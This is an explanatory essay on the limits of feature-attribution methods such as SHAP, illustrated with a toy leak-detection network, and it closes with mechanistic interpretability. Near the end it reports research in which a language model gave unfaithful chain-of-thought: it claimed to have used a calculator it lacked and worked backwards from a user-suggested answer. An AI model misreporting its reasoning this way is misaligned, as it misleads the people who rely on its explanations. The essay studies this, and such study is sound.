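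Heskes and colleagues ask only for a rough causal order and a judgement about whether related features influence one another or share a common cause. They average over every order of arrival, whereas Frye and colleagues count only the orders in which causes come first, which can make the result unstable. For example, if a network outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, averaging over both orders gives each input 1/4 when the output is 1. If only the orders in which causes come first are counted, declaring that one input precedes the other changes the values to 0 and 1/2, even if the first has no effect on the second. Heskes and colleagues left the question of whether causal values meet practitioners' needs to later user studies.

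### Why a display should name its baseline

Each value function suits a different question an operator might have. A fixed baseline taken from the quiet plant shows what separates this alarm from normal running. Marginal values show how the network used its inputs in this case compared with past cases, which helps an engineer decide which instruments to check. Conditional values show how much each reading reveals about the score. They could help an operator who has lost the display for sensor A and wants to know whether B is a good substitute. If the assumed causal order is right, causal values trace the score back to conditions in the plant, which helps someone decide where to intervene.

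An operator cannot tell from the bars alone what the score is being compared with. In the table, the bars add up to 8, 7 or 5.5 depending on the comparison, and an operator who sees a score of 8 beside bars that total 5.5 could reasonably suspect a fault. A label such as "compared with the average of last year's cases, which score 2.5" would explain the gap.

The label should also identify the past cases. In a plant where sensor A read 1 in only 1% of them, the marginal values for the same leak would be about 6.4 for pressure and 1.5 for temperature, instead of 3.25 and 2.25. The network and the case on the screen are the same, but the pressure drop accounts for more of the score because it is rarer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends reporting an attribution's assumptions, including the value function and the reference, along with the result.

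### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues call conflicts between explanations of the same prediction the "disagreement problem". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that they compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. In the leak case, the zero-baseline values (5, 3, 0) and the conditional values (1.5, 2.5, 1.5) have a rank correlation of 0, although three features are too few for this to mean much.

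Comparisons between methods mix several causes of disagreement. The methods may estimate different quantities, or estimate the same quantity with different errors. The results can also depend on how a network's units are arranged. Sundararajan and Najmi considered a network that multiplies three readings. When every reading is 1 and the baseline is 0, the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each, but DeepSHAP gives 1/2 to whichever reading the network multiplies in last and 1/4 to each of the others.

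In 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight Shapley versions for fraud analysts. To isolate the effect of the value function, they used the same type of trained explainer for every version and measured how well the rankings agreed on five datasets. The versions fell into families, and the rankings from those with a zero baseline did not agree with the rankings from those that draw absent features from past cases. No version was best on every technical measure. Versions that concentrated the credit on a few features did better when the researchers added features back in order of importance, but their attributions also changed more when the inputs changed slightly. The study did not include neural networks, for which the amount of disagreement may differ.

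Changing the past cases can reorder the bars even when the value function stays the same, as it did in Hwang and colleagues' repeated runs of SHAP on loan applicants. An engineer can reduce this disagreement by using more past cases. More computation will not make marginal and conditional values agree, because they would differ even if the software calculated both exactly.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that which of two conflicting methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. That is fair as long as nobody has said what the explanation is for. Once an operator asks a specific question, such as whether a faulty sensor B could have caused the leak recommendation, the network's outputs determine the answer. The score is 8 whatever B reads, so B could not have caused the recommendation, and a bar of 1.5 for sensor B is the wrong answer to that question.

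## What an attribution does not tell you about the model's behaviour

Suppose the software has calculated the bars exactly and the display shows which baseline it uses, the quiet plant. For the leak case, the operator sees 5 points for sensor A, 3 for temperature and 0 for sensor B. The operator suspects the thermometer is faulty and wants to know whether the network would still recommend the leak procedure if the temperature were normal. The operator cannot tell from the bars, because networks that behave very differently can have the same bars.

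### Three networks with the same bars

Compare the leak network f with two others:

- g = 5·x1 + 3·x2
- h = 8·max(0, x1) + 6·max(0, x2 − x1)

All three models score 8 in the leak case and 0 in the quiet plant, and with a zero baseline all three have Shapley values of 5, 3 and 0. In g, each reading always contributes the same number of points. In h, temperature contributes 6 points if it is added before pressure and none if it is added after, so its average contribution is also 3.

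| Network | Both readings high | Temperature normal | Sensor A normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| g | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| h | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Each model makes the recommendation only if its score is at least 4. If the temperature were normal, g and h would still make the recommendation, but f would not. If the reading from sensor A were normal, only h would still make it. A faulty thermometer is therefore a reason to doubt f's recommendation, but not g's or h's.

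Subtracting temperature's bar from the score (8 − 3 = 5) gives the right answer for g, because g is a plain sum, but the wrong answer for the other two. The bars do add up to the difference between the current score and the baseline score. A nonzero bar also means that the reading changes the score in at least one mixture of current and baseline readings, so the network must use it. A bar of 0 does not prove that the network ignores the reading, because positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

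Choosing another value function does not solve the problem. If absent readings are filled in from past cases, f has marginal values of 3.25, 2.25 and 0, while g has 2.5, 1.5 and 0, so the bars for f and g now differ. But the linear score 6.5·x1 + 4.5·x2 − 3 has the same marginal values as f and the same score of 8, yet with a normal temperature it would score 3.5, whereas f would score 2.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

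*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is a general problem for attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness is another name for the efficiency axiom. Linearity essentially means that if a score is a sum of separate feature effects, each feature's attribution depends only on its own effect. The theorems also require a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide.

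One more network shows how the bars can mislead even when there are no interactions:

k = 5·max(0, x1) + 12·max(0, x2) − 18·max(0, x2 − 0.5)

In k, the temperature effect rises from 0 to 6 as the reading goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 3 as the reading reaches 1. In g, it rises steadily from 0 to 3. Since both effects start at 0 and end at 3, any complete and linear method with the quiet-plant baseline must give both networks bars of 5, 3 and 0. But if the temperature reading drops from 1 to 0.9, g's score falls to 7.7 and k's rises to 8.6. The positive bar for temperature therefore does not show whether a small change in the reading would raise or lower the score.

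A flexible model can behave in almost any way near the case on the screen and still produce the same attributions, because its behaviour elsewhere can compensate. If the operator knew that the network was linear, they could conclude from a bar of 3 for a reading that rose from 0 to 1 that the slope was 3 everywhere. The compensation also requires baseline cases far enough away for the network to change its behaviour in between.

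Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's conclusion as a statistical test. The user asks a yes-or-no question about the model, such as whether a slightly lower temperature would lower the score, and answers it from the attributions. Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the chance of answering no when it is no. Someone who ignored the bars and said yes at random 70% of the time would have 70% sensitivity and 30% specificity, a total of 100%. By the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher total. For example, the rule "a positive bar means that a lower reading lowers the score" is always right for g and always wrong for k.

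This is a worst-case result, so it does not mean that operators will be wrong half the time. If a plant's networks mostly behave like g, the simple rule will usually work, but operators cannot tell from the bars when it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attributions: describing a model's behaviour near a given case, finding features it should not use, and showing people what they could change to get a different decision. Whoever builds a model can also manipulate its attributions to hide problems with it, and Vidal and Ferry list manipulation among the weaknesses of explanations.

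Plain derivatives are not complete, so the theorem does not cover them. The derivative is 3 for g and −6 for k, which correctly gives the effect of a small temperature change but not of larger changes.

### Running the network on the change itself

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what the user needs to know and then running the model on inputs chosen to find it out. For the suspect thermometer, a single run with the temperature reset to 0 is enough. To find out how wrong the thermometer would have to be to change the recommendation, the software could run the network at 101 temperatures between 0 and 1. These runs would show that the recommendation holds down to a reading of about one third.

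Testing how the model responds when several readings change together takes more runs, because the software has to sample many combinations. In one example from Bilodeau and colleagues, about 20,000 runs are enough, which would take about 20 seconds at a millisecond each. They also compared methods on eight datasets and reported that evaluating the model directly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

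Before running the model directly on changed inputs, someone has to choose which change to test. Software can add an attribution to every alarm without knowing what the operator is worried about, but it can test the effect of a faulty thermometer only if a designer or operator has thought of that possibility. Direct runs can also use combinations of readings that working sensors would not produce, such as sensor A at 0 with sensor B still at 1. The result is useful if the operator suspects that one sensor has failed, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do when the pressure returns to normal, because both readings would then change.

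### Relevant and irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values can rank the wrong features first. In their argument, a set of features is sufficient if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the output, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

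For the leak recommendation, the minimal sufficient sets distinguish the three networks that had the same bars:

- f: sensor A and temperature together
- g: sensor A alone
- h: sensor A alone, or temperature alone

Temperature is therefore irrelevant to g's recommendation, even though its bar is 3. This mismatch is not yet a fair criticism, because the bar explains the score and the sufficient set explains the recommendation. Marques-Silva and Huang's examples are stronger because they apply both measures to the same yes-or-no output.

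One of their examples can be pictured as a system that warns of a faulty smoke detector. It has four inputs that can be 0 or 1: a maintenance switch (x1) and three detectors (x2, x3 and x4). It gives a warning only if the switch is off and exactly one detector is active. In the case to explain, all four inputs are 0, so there is no warning. While all three detectors are inactive, the switch makes no difference. The three detectors form the only minimal sufficient set, so the switch is irrelevant.

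Marques-Silva and Huang calculate the Shapley values by averaging over all combinations of the absent inputs, with equal probability. Three of the 16 combinations give a warning, so the starting value is 3/16. Learning that the switch is off raises it to 3/8. If the states of all three detectors are known first, the value falls to 0 and the switch then adds nothing. Averaged over all orders, the switch gets 0.172 and each detector gets −0.120, so the irrelevant switch has the longest bar.

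Marques-Silva and Huang argue that the switch cannot help to change the output. If the detectors stay inactive, turning the switch on produces no warning, and if one detector becomes active, the warning appears without anyone touching the switch. This is their reply to a possible defence based on the signs of the attributions, which differ because the switch being off makes a warning more likely while the inactive detectors make one less likely.

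They also checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the longest bar in at least one case. The problem is much less frequent when counted by case, with about one instance of the first kind for every ten cases and one of the second kind for every 630. Most of these functions also look nothing like a trained network. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of yes-or-no inputs, but does not show how often this happens in practice.

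The reverse error is possible too, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, show with only two inputs:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When x1 and x2 are both 1, the output is 1, and x1 alone guarantees it. The average output is 3/4 when neither input is known, 1 when only x1 is known, and 5/4 when only x2 is known. Adding x1 therefore raises the average output by 1/4 if it comes first and lowers it by 1/4 if it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, which is 0, while x2 gets 1/4 even though it is irrelevant here.

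These models jump between a few fixed outputs, whereas a ReLU network's score changes continuously with its readings. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) addresses this objection with a continuous model whose steepness has a fixed limit. The relevant feature still gets an attribution of 0, and the irrelevant one gets 1/2. A smooth response therefore does not prevent misleading attributions, although this model was designed to show the problem rather than trained on real data.

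### Corrected scores

The critics propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function, so that a coalition is worth 1 if it is a sufficient set and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets a score of 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. In the smoke-detector example, the three detectors get 1/3 each and the switch gets 0. In the two-input example, x1 gets 1 and x2 gets 0.

For the leak recommendation, the corrected scores for f are 1/2 each for sensor A and temperature, while for g sensor A scores 1. These scores distinguish f from g, which the original bars could not do, but not f from h, where each reading also scores 1/2. An operator who saw two equal scores would not know whether the advice needs both readings or whether either is enough. The list of minimal sufficient sets shows which is the case.

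If the output is a number instead of a recommendation, someone must choose how large a change counts. If leak scores within 4 points of the current 8 count as the same, sensor A and temperature get 1/2 each. If the limit is 6 points, sensor A is sufficient alone, because the score cannot fall below 2 while sensor A reads 1, so temperature gets nothing.

The 2024 paper proves that corrected scores are NP-hard to compute even for some kinds of model whose ordinary SHAP scores are quick to compute. A simpler method replaces the model's output with 1 when it matches the current prediction and 0 otherwise, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. On six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases. The modified version never did, but Létoffé and colleagues acknowledge that it does not guarantee correct rankings in general.

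The 2026 paper describes nuSHAP, a program that estimates the fully corrected scores by sampling random orders. For complex models, it treats a set of features as sufficient if no case in a sample contradicts it, without checking every possible input. The sample can come from the model or from its training data, and the choice can change the scores. In the leak plant's records, every case with high readings from sensor B and the thermometer also has a high reading from sensor A, so a sample from these records makes B and temperature together count as sufficient. The corrected scores become 1/6 for sensor A, 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for sensor B, so sensor B has a bar again even though the model does not use it.

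Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's feature rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies iris flowers and 0 for a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that the two methods' rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but that claim is too strong for the small decision trees. The low overlap elsewhere shows that the choice of method affects the ranking, but it cannot show which ranking is more useful, because the two programs measure different things.

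### Average contribution or logical necessity

The main reply to the critique is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over coalitions, whereas relevance concerns which features are needed to guarantee an output. A feature can score high on one measure and low on the other without either calculation being wrong. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) rejects this reply, arguing that if a crucial feature can get 0 while one that serves no purpose gets the largest value, no interpretation of the numbers could stop them from misleading decision-makers.

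The dispute is partly about what "no influence" means. The null-player axiom guarantees a value of 0 only to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. The maintenance switch does not qualify, because it matters whenever exactly one detector is active. The critics instead judge the switch by its influence at the detectors' current readings, where it has none.

The reply is right that the Shapley value has a clear meaning. Someone who knew nothing about the four inputs and then learned that the switch was off would correctly double their estimate of the chance of a warning. But the operator can already see all four readings. If they want to know what is keeping the warning off, the critics' answer is better, and a chart that ranks the switch as the most important input would be misleading. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* warns that such scores may lead people to look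 at the wrong causes of predictions. That is plausible, but proofs about functions cannot establish a claim about people.

Relevance also has weaknesses, because it depends on a guarantee that must hold for every possible input, and one very unlikely exception breaks it. In a network with hundreds of readings, nearly all might be relevant because each could overturn the output in some rare combination. An average reflects how often a reading matters, so it is more useful to an engineer deciding which inputs the network generally relies on.

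### Showing interactions separately

Some of the lost information comes back if the display stops dividing joint effects among single readings. An interaction index gives a pair of features its own number. For features i and j, the basic calculation is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

This is how much the two features jointly add, beyond what each adds separately, when the features in S are already present. The Shapley interaction index averages this amount over every coalition S that contains neither feature, with weights |S|!·(n − |S| − 2)!/(n − 1)!. In the leak case, sensor B makes no difference, so the index for pressure and temperature in f is 8 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 6.

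| Network | Pressure alone | Temperature alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| g | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| h | 8 | 6 | −6 |

Adding half the interaction to each reading gives back 5 and 3 in every row. With three numbers instead of two, the operator can tell the networks apart. A positive interaction means that the readings reinforce each other, and the −6 for h means that they partly replace each other.

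Showing interactions between readings gives the operator much more to read. Thirty readings have 435 pairs, and 391 readings have 76,245. Pairs may not be enough, since the smoke-detector warning depends on all three detectors and the switch together. Including groups of three would add nearly ten million numbers for 391 readings. A display could show only the largest interactions, but the software would have to find them first, and many small ones could add up to a large effect.

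Grouping features in advance is a less demanding option. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that giving each feature one number can fail even for extremely simple functions with a single group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' result relies on complex functions made of many linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* also gives a positive result for attributions to groups, and proposes networks that learn suitable groups during training.

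Interaction indices and groups still describe the network only at the points where the value function evaluates it. Networks g and k have the same main effects and no interaction, yet their scores move in opposite directions when the temperature falls slightly. Interactions computed against the quiet-plant baseline cannot reveal this difference, because it occurs at readings between the baseline and the current one.

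### What would change the advice

A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that leads to a different output, answers this question directly. For the leak recommendation, the software would

minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to f(x′) < 4

where x is the current case and x′ is the altered one. Starting from (1, 1, 1), the advice from f disappears if sensor A reads just under 0.5 or if the temperature reads just under one third. For g, no change in temperature alone is enough, and sensor A would have to read less than 0.2. For h, both readings would have to fall. An operator can use these answers to decide which instruments to check before acting.

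The same logic that defines relevant features also gives the minimal sets of features whose values, if changed, could change the output. Létoffé and colleagues call these sets contrastive explanations. They are sensor A alone or temperature alone for f, sensor A for g, and both features together for h. Each contrastive explanation shares at least one feature with every minimal sufficient set, and the complete list of either kind of set can be worked out from the complete list of the other. A feature that appears in no contrastive explanation is irrelevant.

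A single counterfactual is easy to read but incomplete. "The advice would change if sensor A read below 0.5" is true of f, but it leaves out the thermometer, and a different thermometer reading could also cancel the advice. An operator who checked only sensor A might miss the fault. Showing several counterfactuals would help, but a network with many readings can have far too many to list.

The smallest change also depends on how the software measures distance. If it adds up the changes in the readings, the smallest change for f is to lower sensor A to just under 0.5. If it uses straight-line distance, it is to lower sensor A to about 0.68 and temperature to about 0.76. Both answers are correct, but only the second directs the operator to the temperature reading.

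Small changes may also be unrealistic. In the plant, sensor A's reading never falls without sensor B's unless one of the sensors fails. Létoffé and colleagues note that a contrastive explanation is also an adversarial example, an input altered so that the model's output changes. For an image network, the nearest adversarial example may differ from the original by a few pixels, too slightly for a person to notice. This reveals a weakness in the network but doesn't help anyone understand the picture.

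Counterfactuals can also be unstable. Suppose a system gives a warning whenever a reading is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.49, the smallest change that stops the warning is to lower the reading, but at 0.51 it is to raise it. Any explanation that always gives the smallest change must therefore reverse direction between these two almost identical readings.

The smallest change is also hard to find. A quick search may return a change that works but miss a smaller one. Vidal and Ferry describe how optimisation software can prove that a change is the smallest, and can limit the search to plausible changes that someone could make. They note that such methods are hard to scale to large problems.

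### Changing the score and changing the plant

Even a perfect counterfactual describes the network, while the operator wants to protect the plant. If sensor A read below 0.5, the network would stop recommending the leak procedure. An operator could get that reading by recalibrating the sensor, but fluid would still escape from the pipe. Restoring the real pressure might not help either, because the pressure drop is a result of the leak. Running the pump faster would return the pressure readings to normal and reduce the score to 0, but the higher pressure could make the leak worse.

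The same mistake is possible in a hospital. Suppose a network predicts a patient's risk of death and uses their current drugs as features. Doctors give one of the drugs only to the sickest patients, so people who take it die more often, and the network has learned to predict a higher risk for them. The drug gets a large attribution, and the simplest counterfactual that lowers the predicted risk is to stop giving it, but this might deprive the patient of the treatment keeping them alive. The attribution can be exact and the prediction accurate, because the drug does help to identify patients at high risk.

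Causal Shapley values do not remove this gap, because they still divide the network's score. Whether an action would stop the leak depends on its effect on the pipe, which may not be among the features.

To find that out, the operator needs knowledge of the plant or a test on the plant itself. For example, the operator could close the valves at both ends of a section of pipe and watch whether the pressure inside keeps falling, which would show whether that section is leaking. The bars show that the network used the pressure reading, so they can help the operator choose where to look first, but the test result does not depend on the network.

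## Why an attribution is not the network's reasoning

Even when the bars correctly show which readings a network used, they don't show the steps between those readings and the score. Exact Shapley values are calculated only from the inputs the software submits and the scores the network returns, without using the hidden units. Two networks that return the same score for every input therefore have the same Shapley values, even if they compute those scores differently.

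### Two networks with identical scores

Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for all inputs. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give equivalent networks identical attributions. They argue that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't refer to the network's implementation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that satisfy the axiom.

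The leak network f has an equivalent, q, with a very different hidden unit:

- f = 6·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) + 2·max(0, x1)
- q = 8·x1 + 6·x2 − 6 + 6·max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)

f and q are equal because max(0, t) = t + max(0, −t) for any number t. We get q by applying this identity to the combined unit in f and replacing max(0, x1) with x1, since the readings are never negative.

| Case | Combined unit in f | Hidden unit in q | Score of both |
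|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet plant | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pressure drop only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Temperature rise only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both readings high | 1 | 0 | 8 |

The unit in f activates when both readings are high and adds points to the score. The unit in q activates when both are low and cancels the −6 in the formula. An engineer who searched q for a leak detector would find only a unit that detects quiet running and is inactive during a leak.

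No attribution that satisfies the axiom can show this difference. For both networks, the Shapley values and integrated gradients are 5, 3 and 0, and the derivatives are 8, 6 and 0. Interaction indices, counterfactuals and direct runs on changed inputs also use only the network's outputs, so they can't distinguish f from q.

Breaking the axiom does not solve the problem. DeepLIFT works backwards through the hidden units, and Sundararajan and colleagues give two equivalent networks for which its results differ:

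- max(0, max(0, x1) − 1 − max(0, x2))
- max(0, max(0, x1 − 1) − max(0, x2))

With readings of 3 and 1 and a zero baseline, DeepLIFT gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network but 2 and −1 for the other. An operator cannot tell from those numbers what the hidden units detect. For both f and q, DeepLIFT gives 5, 3 and 0, so its attributions do not show the difference between f and q.

The axiom is sensible for a method that divides credit among inputs, since bars that changed with irrelevant details of training would be confusing. But it also means that the attributions can't show how the network works. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network".

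### What an account of the reasoning would contain

A fuller account would identify the intermediate quantities the network calculates, explain what each represents and how they combine, and show by experiment that the output depends on them. In f, these quantities are the amount by which pressure and temperature together exceed 1, and the pressure reading.

Changing a hidden unit while keeping the readings fixed can distinguish f from q, which no test on their inputs can do. Forcing the combined unit in f to 0 during a leak lowers the score from 8 to 2, which removes the recommendation. Forcing the hidden unit in q to 0 changes nothing, because it already outputs 0.

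Research of this kind is called mechanistic interpretability. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, consider attribution methods such as SHAP useful for debugging and initial checks, but insufficient when someone needs an explanation of the internal computation. They propose several tests for claims about internal components, including two scores:

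- Necessity = 1 − (performance with the component disabled) / (normal performance)
- Sufficiency = (performance with only that component active) / (normal performance)

If the leak score is the measure of performance, disabling the combined unit in f leaves 2 of the 8 points, so its necessity is 0.75. Keeping only that unit active gives 6 points, so its sufficiency is also 0.75. The hidden unit in q has a necessity of 0 in the same case. Barez and colleagues also ask whether a finding survives a change of random seed, and whether people who have the explanation predict the model's behaviour better than people without it.

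### Tracing an unstated diagnosis

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for intermediate steps in Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a more readable replacement for part of the model, with 30 million units that often respond to one recognisable concept each. For a given prompt, they graphed how these units influenced one another and the next word.

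*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines the strength of each link in such a graph as the activity of the source unit multiplied by its effective influence on the target. In the leak case, the link from the combined unit to the score has a strength of 1 × 6 = 6 in f and 0 × 6 = 0 in q, so the graphs differ even though the attributions are the same.

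One of Lindsey and colleagues' prompts describes a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one further symptom a doctor should ask about, and it answered visual disturbances.

In the graph, the patient's details activated concept units for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that involves high blood pressure. Those units activated units for other signs of the condition, including visual disturbances. The prompt does not contain the word "preeclampsia." Units for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia units in the original model, its most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

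Scores for the words in the prompt might correctly rank pregnancy and blood pressure highest, since these most strongly influenced the preeclampsia units. The scores could not show the diagnosis of preeclampsia, because it was not one of the inputs. A doctor who had already ruled out preeclampsia would want to know that the suggested question depended on that diagnosis.

In a simpler, more direct test, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered Austin, and the graph showed both a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas units with activity for California, the model answered Sacramento, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. High input scores for "Dallas" and "capital" would have been equally consistent with a memorised answer and with this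 two-step calculation.

### How much researchers can trace

Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even those show only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs are built from a replacement model that does not perfectly reproduce the original, and nobody can interpret the parts of the graph that represent the difference.

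The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the graphs can't show why the model drew on one word instead of another. They also don't show why a unit stayed inactive, which an operator would need to know after an alarm failed to appear.

The preeclampsia case was a textbook one. Another prompt described a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. The answer would help distinguish two possible heart conditions, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared them. Reading a graph is also slow for a live display. Lindsey and colleagues say an experienced reader usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, and checking it can take longer.

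In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness and poor scaling among the main limitations. Most methods explain a single word of output, whereas a long answer involves many interacting steps. Many of the concept units that researchers extract may have no causal role, and identifying a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. They consider these open challenges, not fundamental barriers. They also list transfer beyond transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as an open problem, so operators whose plant uses another kind of network as an adviser cannot assume that the methods will work on it.

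There is little evidence on whether people outside the field can use internal explanations. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows which words each layer's internal state is closest to. Users can drag a state from one prompt into another and see whether the answer changes. A study with 61 non-experts was inconclusive on whether participants learned more with this tool than with an existing teaching tool. The new tool did encourage experimentation, since 21 of its 32 users wrote their own prompts, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group.

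Lincroft and colleagues ran an earlier workshop in which nine of the ten philosophy graduate students who finished the tutorial found signs of interesting behaviour on their own prompts, but participants struggled to draw general conclusions. An operator would have the same difficulty turning one traced alarm into a rule for the next.

*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an interface that shows ordinary users how their instructions to a chatbot affect its internal activity. Participants trusted the system more after using it, but were no more confident that they could predict its behaviour. The paper presents this as a sign that the display did not cause overconfidence. In a control room it would be a mixed result, because operators who trust a system more without understanding it better may also follow its mistaken recommendations more readily. Both studies tested learners or ordinary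 users, not operators at work.

Turning the results into plain sentences adds another source of error. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) describes a tool that does this for both input scores and traced graphs. An automatic check confirmed 59 of 68 statements about gradient-based scores and 56 of 61 about integrated gradients. About one statement in ten failed, and the check did not test whether the scores themselves were a good guide to the model.

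### Reasoning that a model writes out

Language models can also explain themselves in words. Unlike input scores, these explanations can state an intermediate conclusion that an operator, such as a doctor, could disagree with. After suggesting visual disturbances, Claude 3.5 Haiku added that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia, which matched the intermediate step in the graph.

In other cases the written account did not match the computation. The model correctly gave 95 as the sum of 36 and 59. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations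 in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

The steps a model writes before its answer, called chain-of-thought reasoning, can be more closely tied to the result, because the model uses its earlier text as input when it generates later words. These steps can still be misleading. In one problem, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not calculate directly, and it wrote that it had used a calculator, though it did not have one. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

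When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to reach the new one. When the problem used a square root that the model could calculate, the model always reached the correct result, whatever the user suggested. An operator can run the same test without access to the hidden units by resubmitting the case with a different suspected cause. If the model gives equally confident reasons for the new cause, the operator should not treat either set as independent support.

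The 2026 work on unfaithful chain-of-thought reasoning applies tracing to the written steps. It builds a graph for each sentence to compare with the internal computation. Any such check is limited by how much of the computation the graphs capture.

Sometimes a different model writes the explanation than the one that produced the score. A language model given only the plant's readings and the leak recommendation might cite sensor B as a reason, and that explanation would be plausible but unfaithful.

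### Models that people can read directly

Rudin argues that organisations should use models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. She thinks relying on such explanations is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. A bar chart of attributions is simpler than the network because it leaves things out, and the operator can't see what is missing. With a readable model, the operator can follow the actual calculation.

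The leak network has a readable replacement. For readings between 0 and 1, its recommendation is the same as this rule:

recommend the leak procedure if 4·x1 + 3·x2 ≥ 5

An operator could check the rule by hand, and it uses the same thresholds as the network. The rule doesn't reproduce the score, but the operator acts on the recommendation rather than the score.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box. It says that machine learning developed mainly for low-stakes tasks such as online advertising and handwriting recognition, but that one error can be too many in high-stakes ones. It also says that most people who use machine learning do not try to create an interpretable model.

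Rudin's power-grid work suggests that a readable model may lose little accuracy on tables of named readings, although that is only one project. An organisation can check this on its own data by building both kinds of model and comparing their errors.

The trade-off is harder to avoid with images and free text, where individual inputs mean little. One approach is a concept bottleneck model, a network that must first estimate a list of concepts chosen by people and then base its output on those estimates. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy falls when the list leaves out something relevant. Newer versions recover the accuracy by letting through extra information that people can't interpret.

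Another reply is that even a readable model becomes hard to follow when it uses hundreds of readings. Some systems combine readable rules with a black box. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes one that extracts clinical data by joining the language model GPT-4 to rule-based expert systems. The paper says that the system's transparency allowed radiologists to use it confidently while keeping oversight. Users can inspect the rules, but GPT-4 remains a black box.

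### Does an operator need the mechanism?

Perhaps an operator doesn't need to know what the hidden units compute. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, because experience had shown that it worked. Operators also rely on pumps and instruments that they could not design. On this view, they can also rely on a network whose recommendations have been good in similar cases, and engineers should spend their time testing the network instead of tracing its computations.

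*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a standard that supports part of this argument. It measures the behavioural value of an explanation by how much more accurate people's decisions are with it than without it. By this standard, a correct description of the hidden units would have no behavioural value for an operator whose decisions stayed the same. For example, the networks f and q give the same advice in every case, so the operator has no reason to care which one the plant uses.

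However, this standard does not measure faithfulness. The same paper reanalysed an experiment on spotting deceptive hotel reviews and found that participants did better even with heatmaps that highlighted random words.

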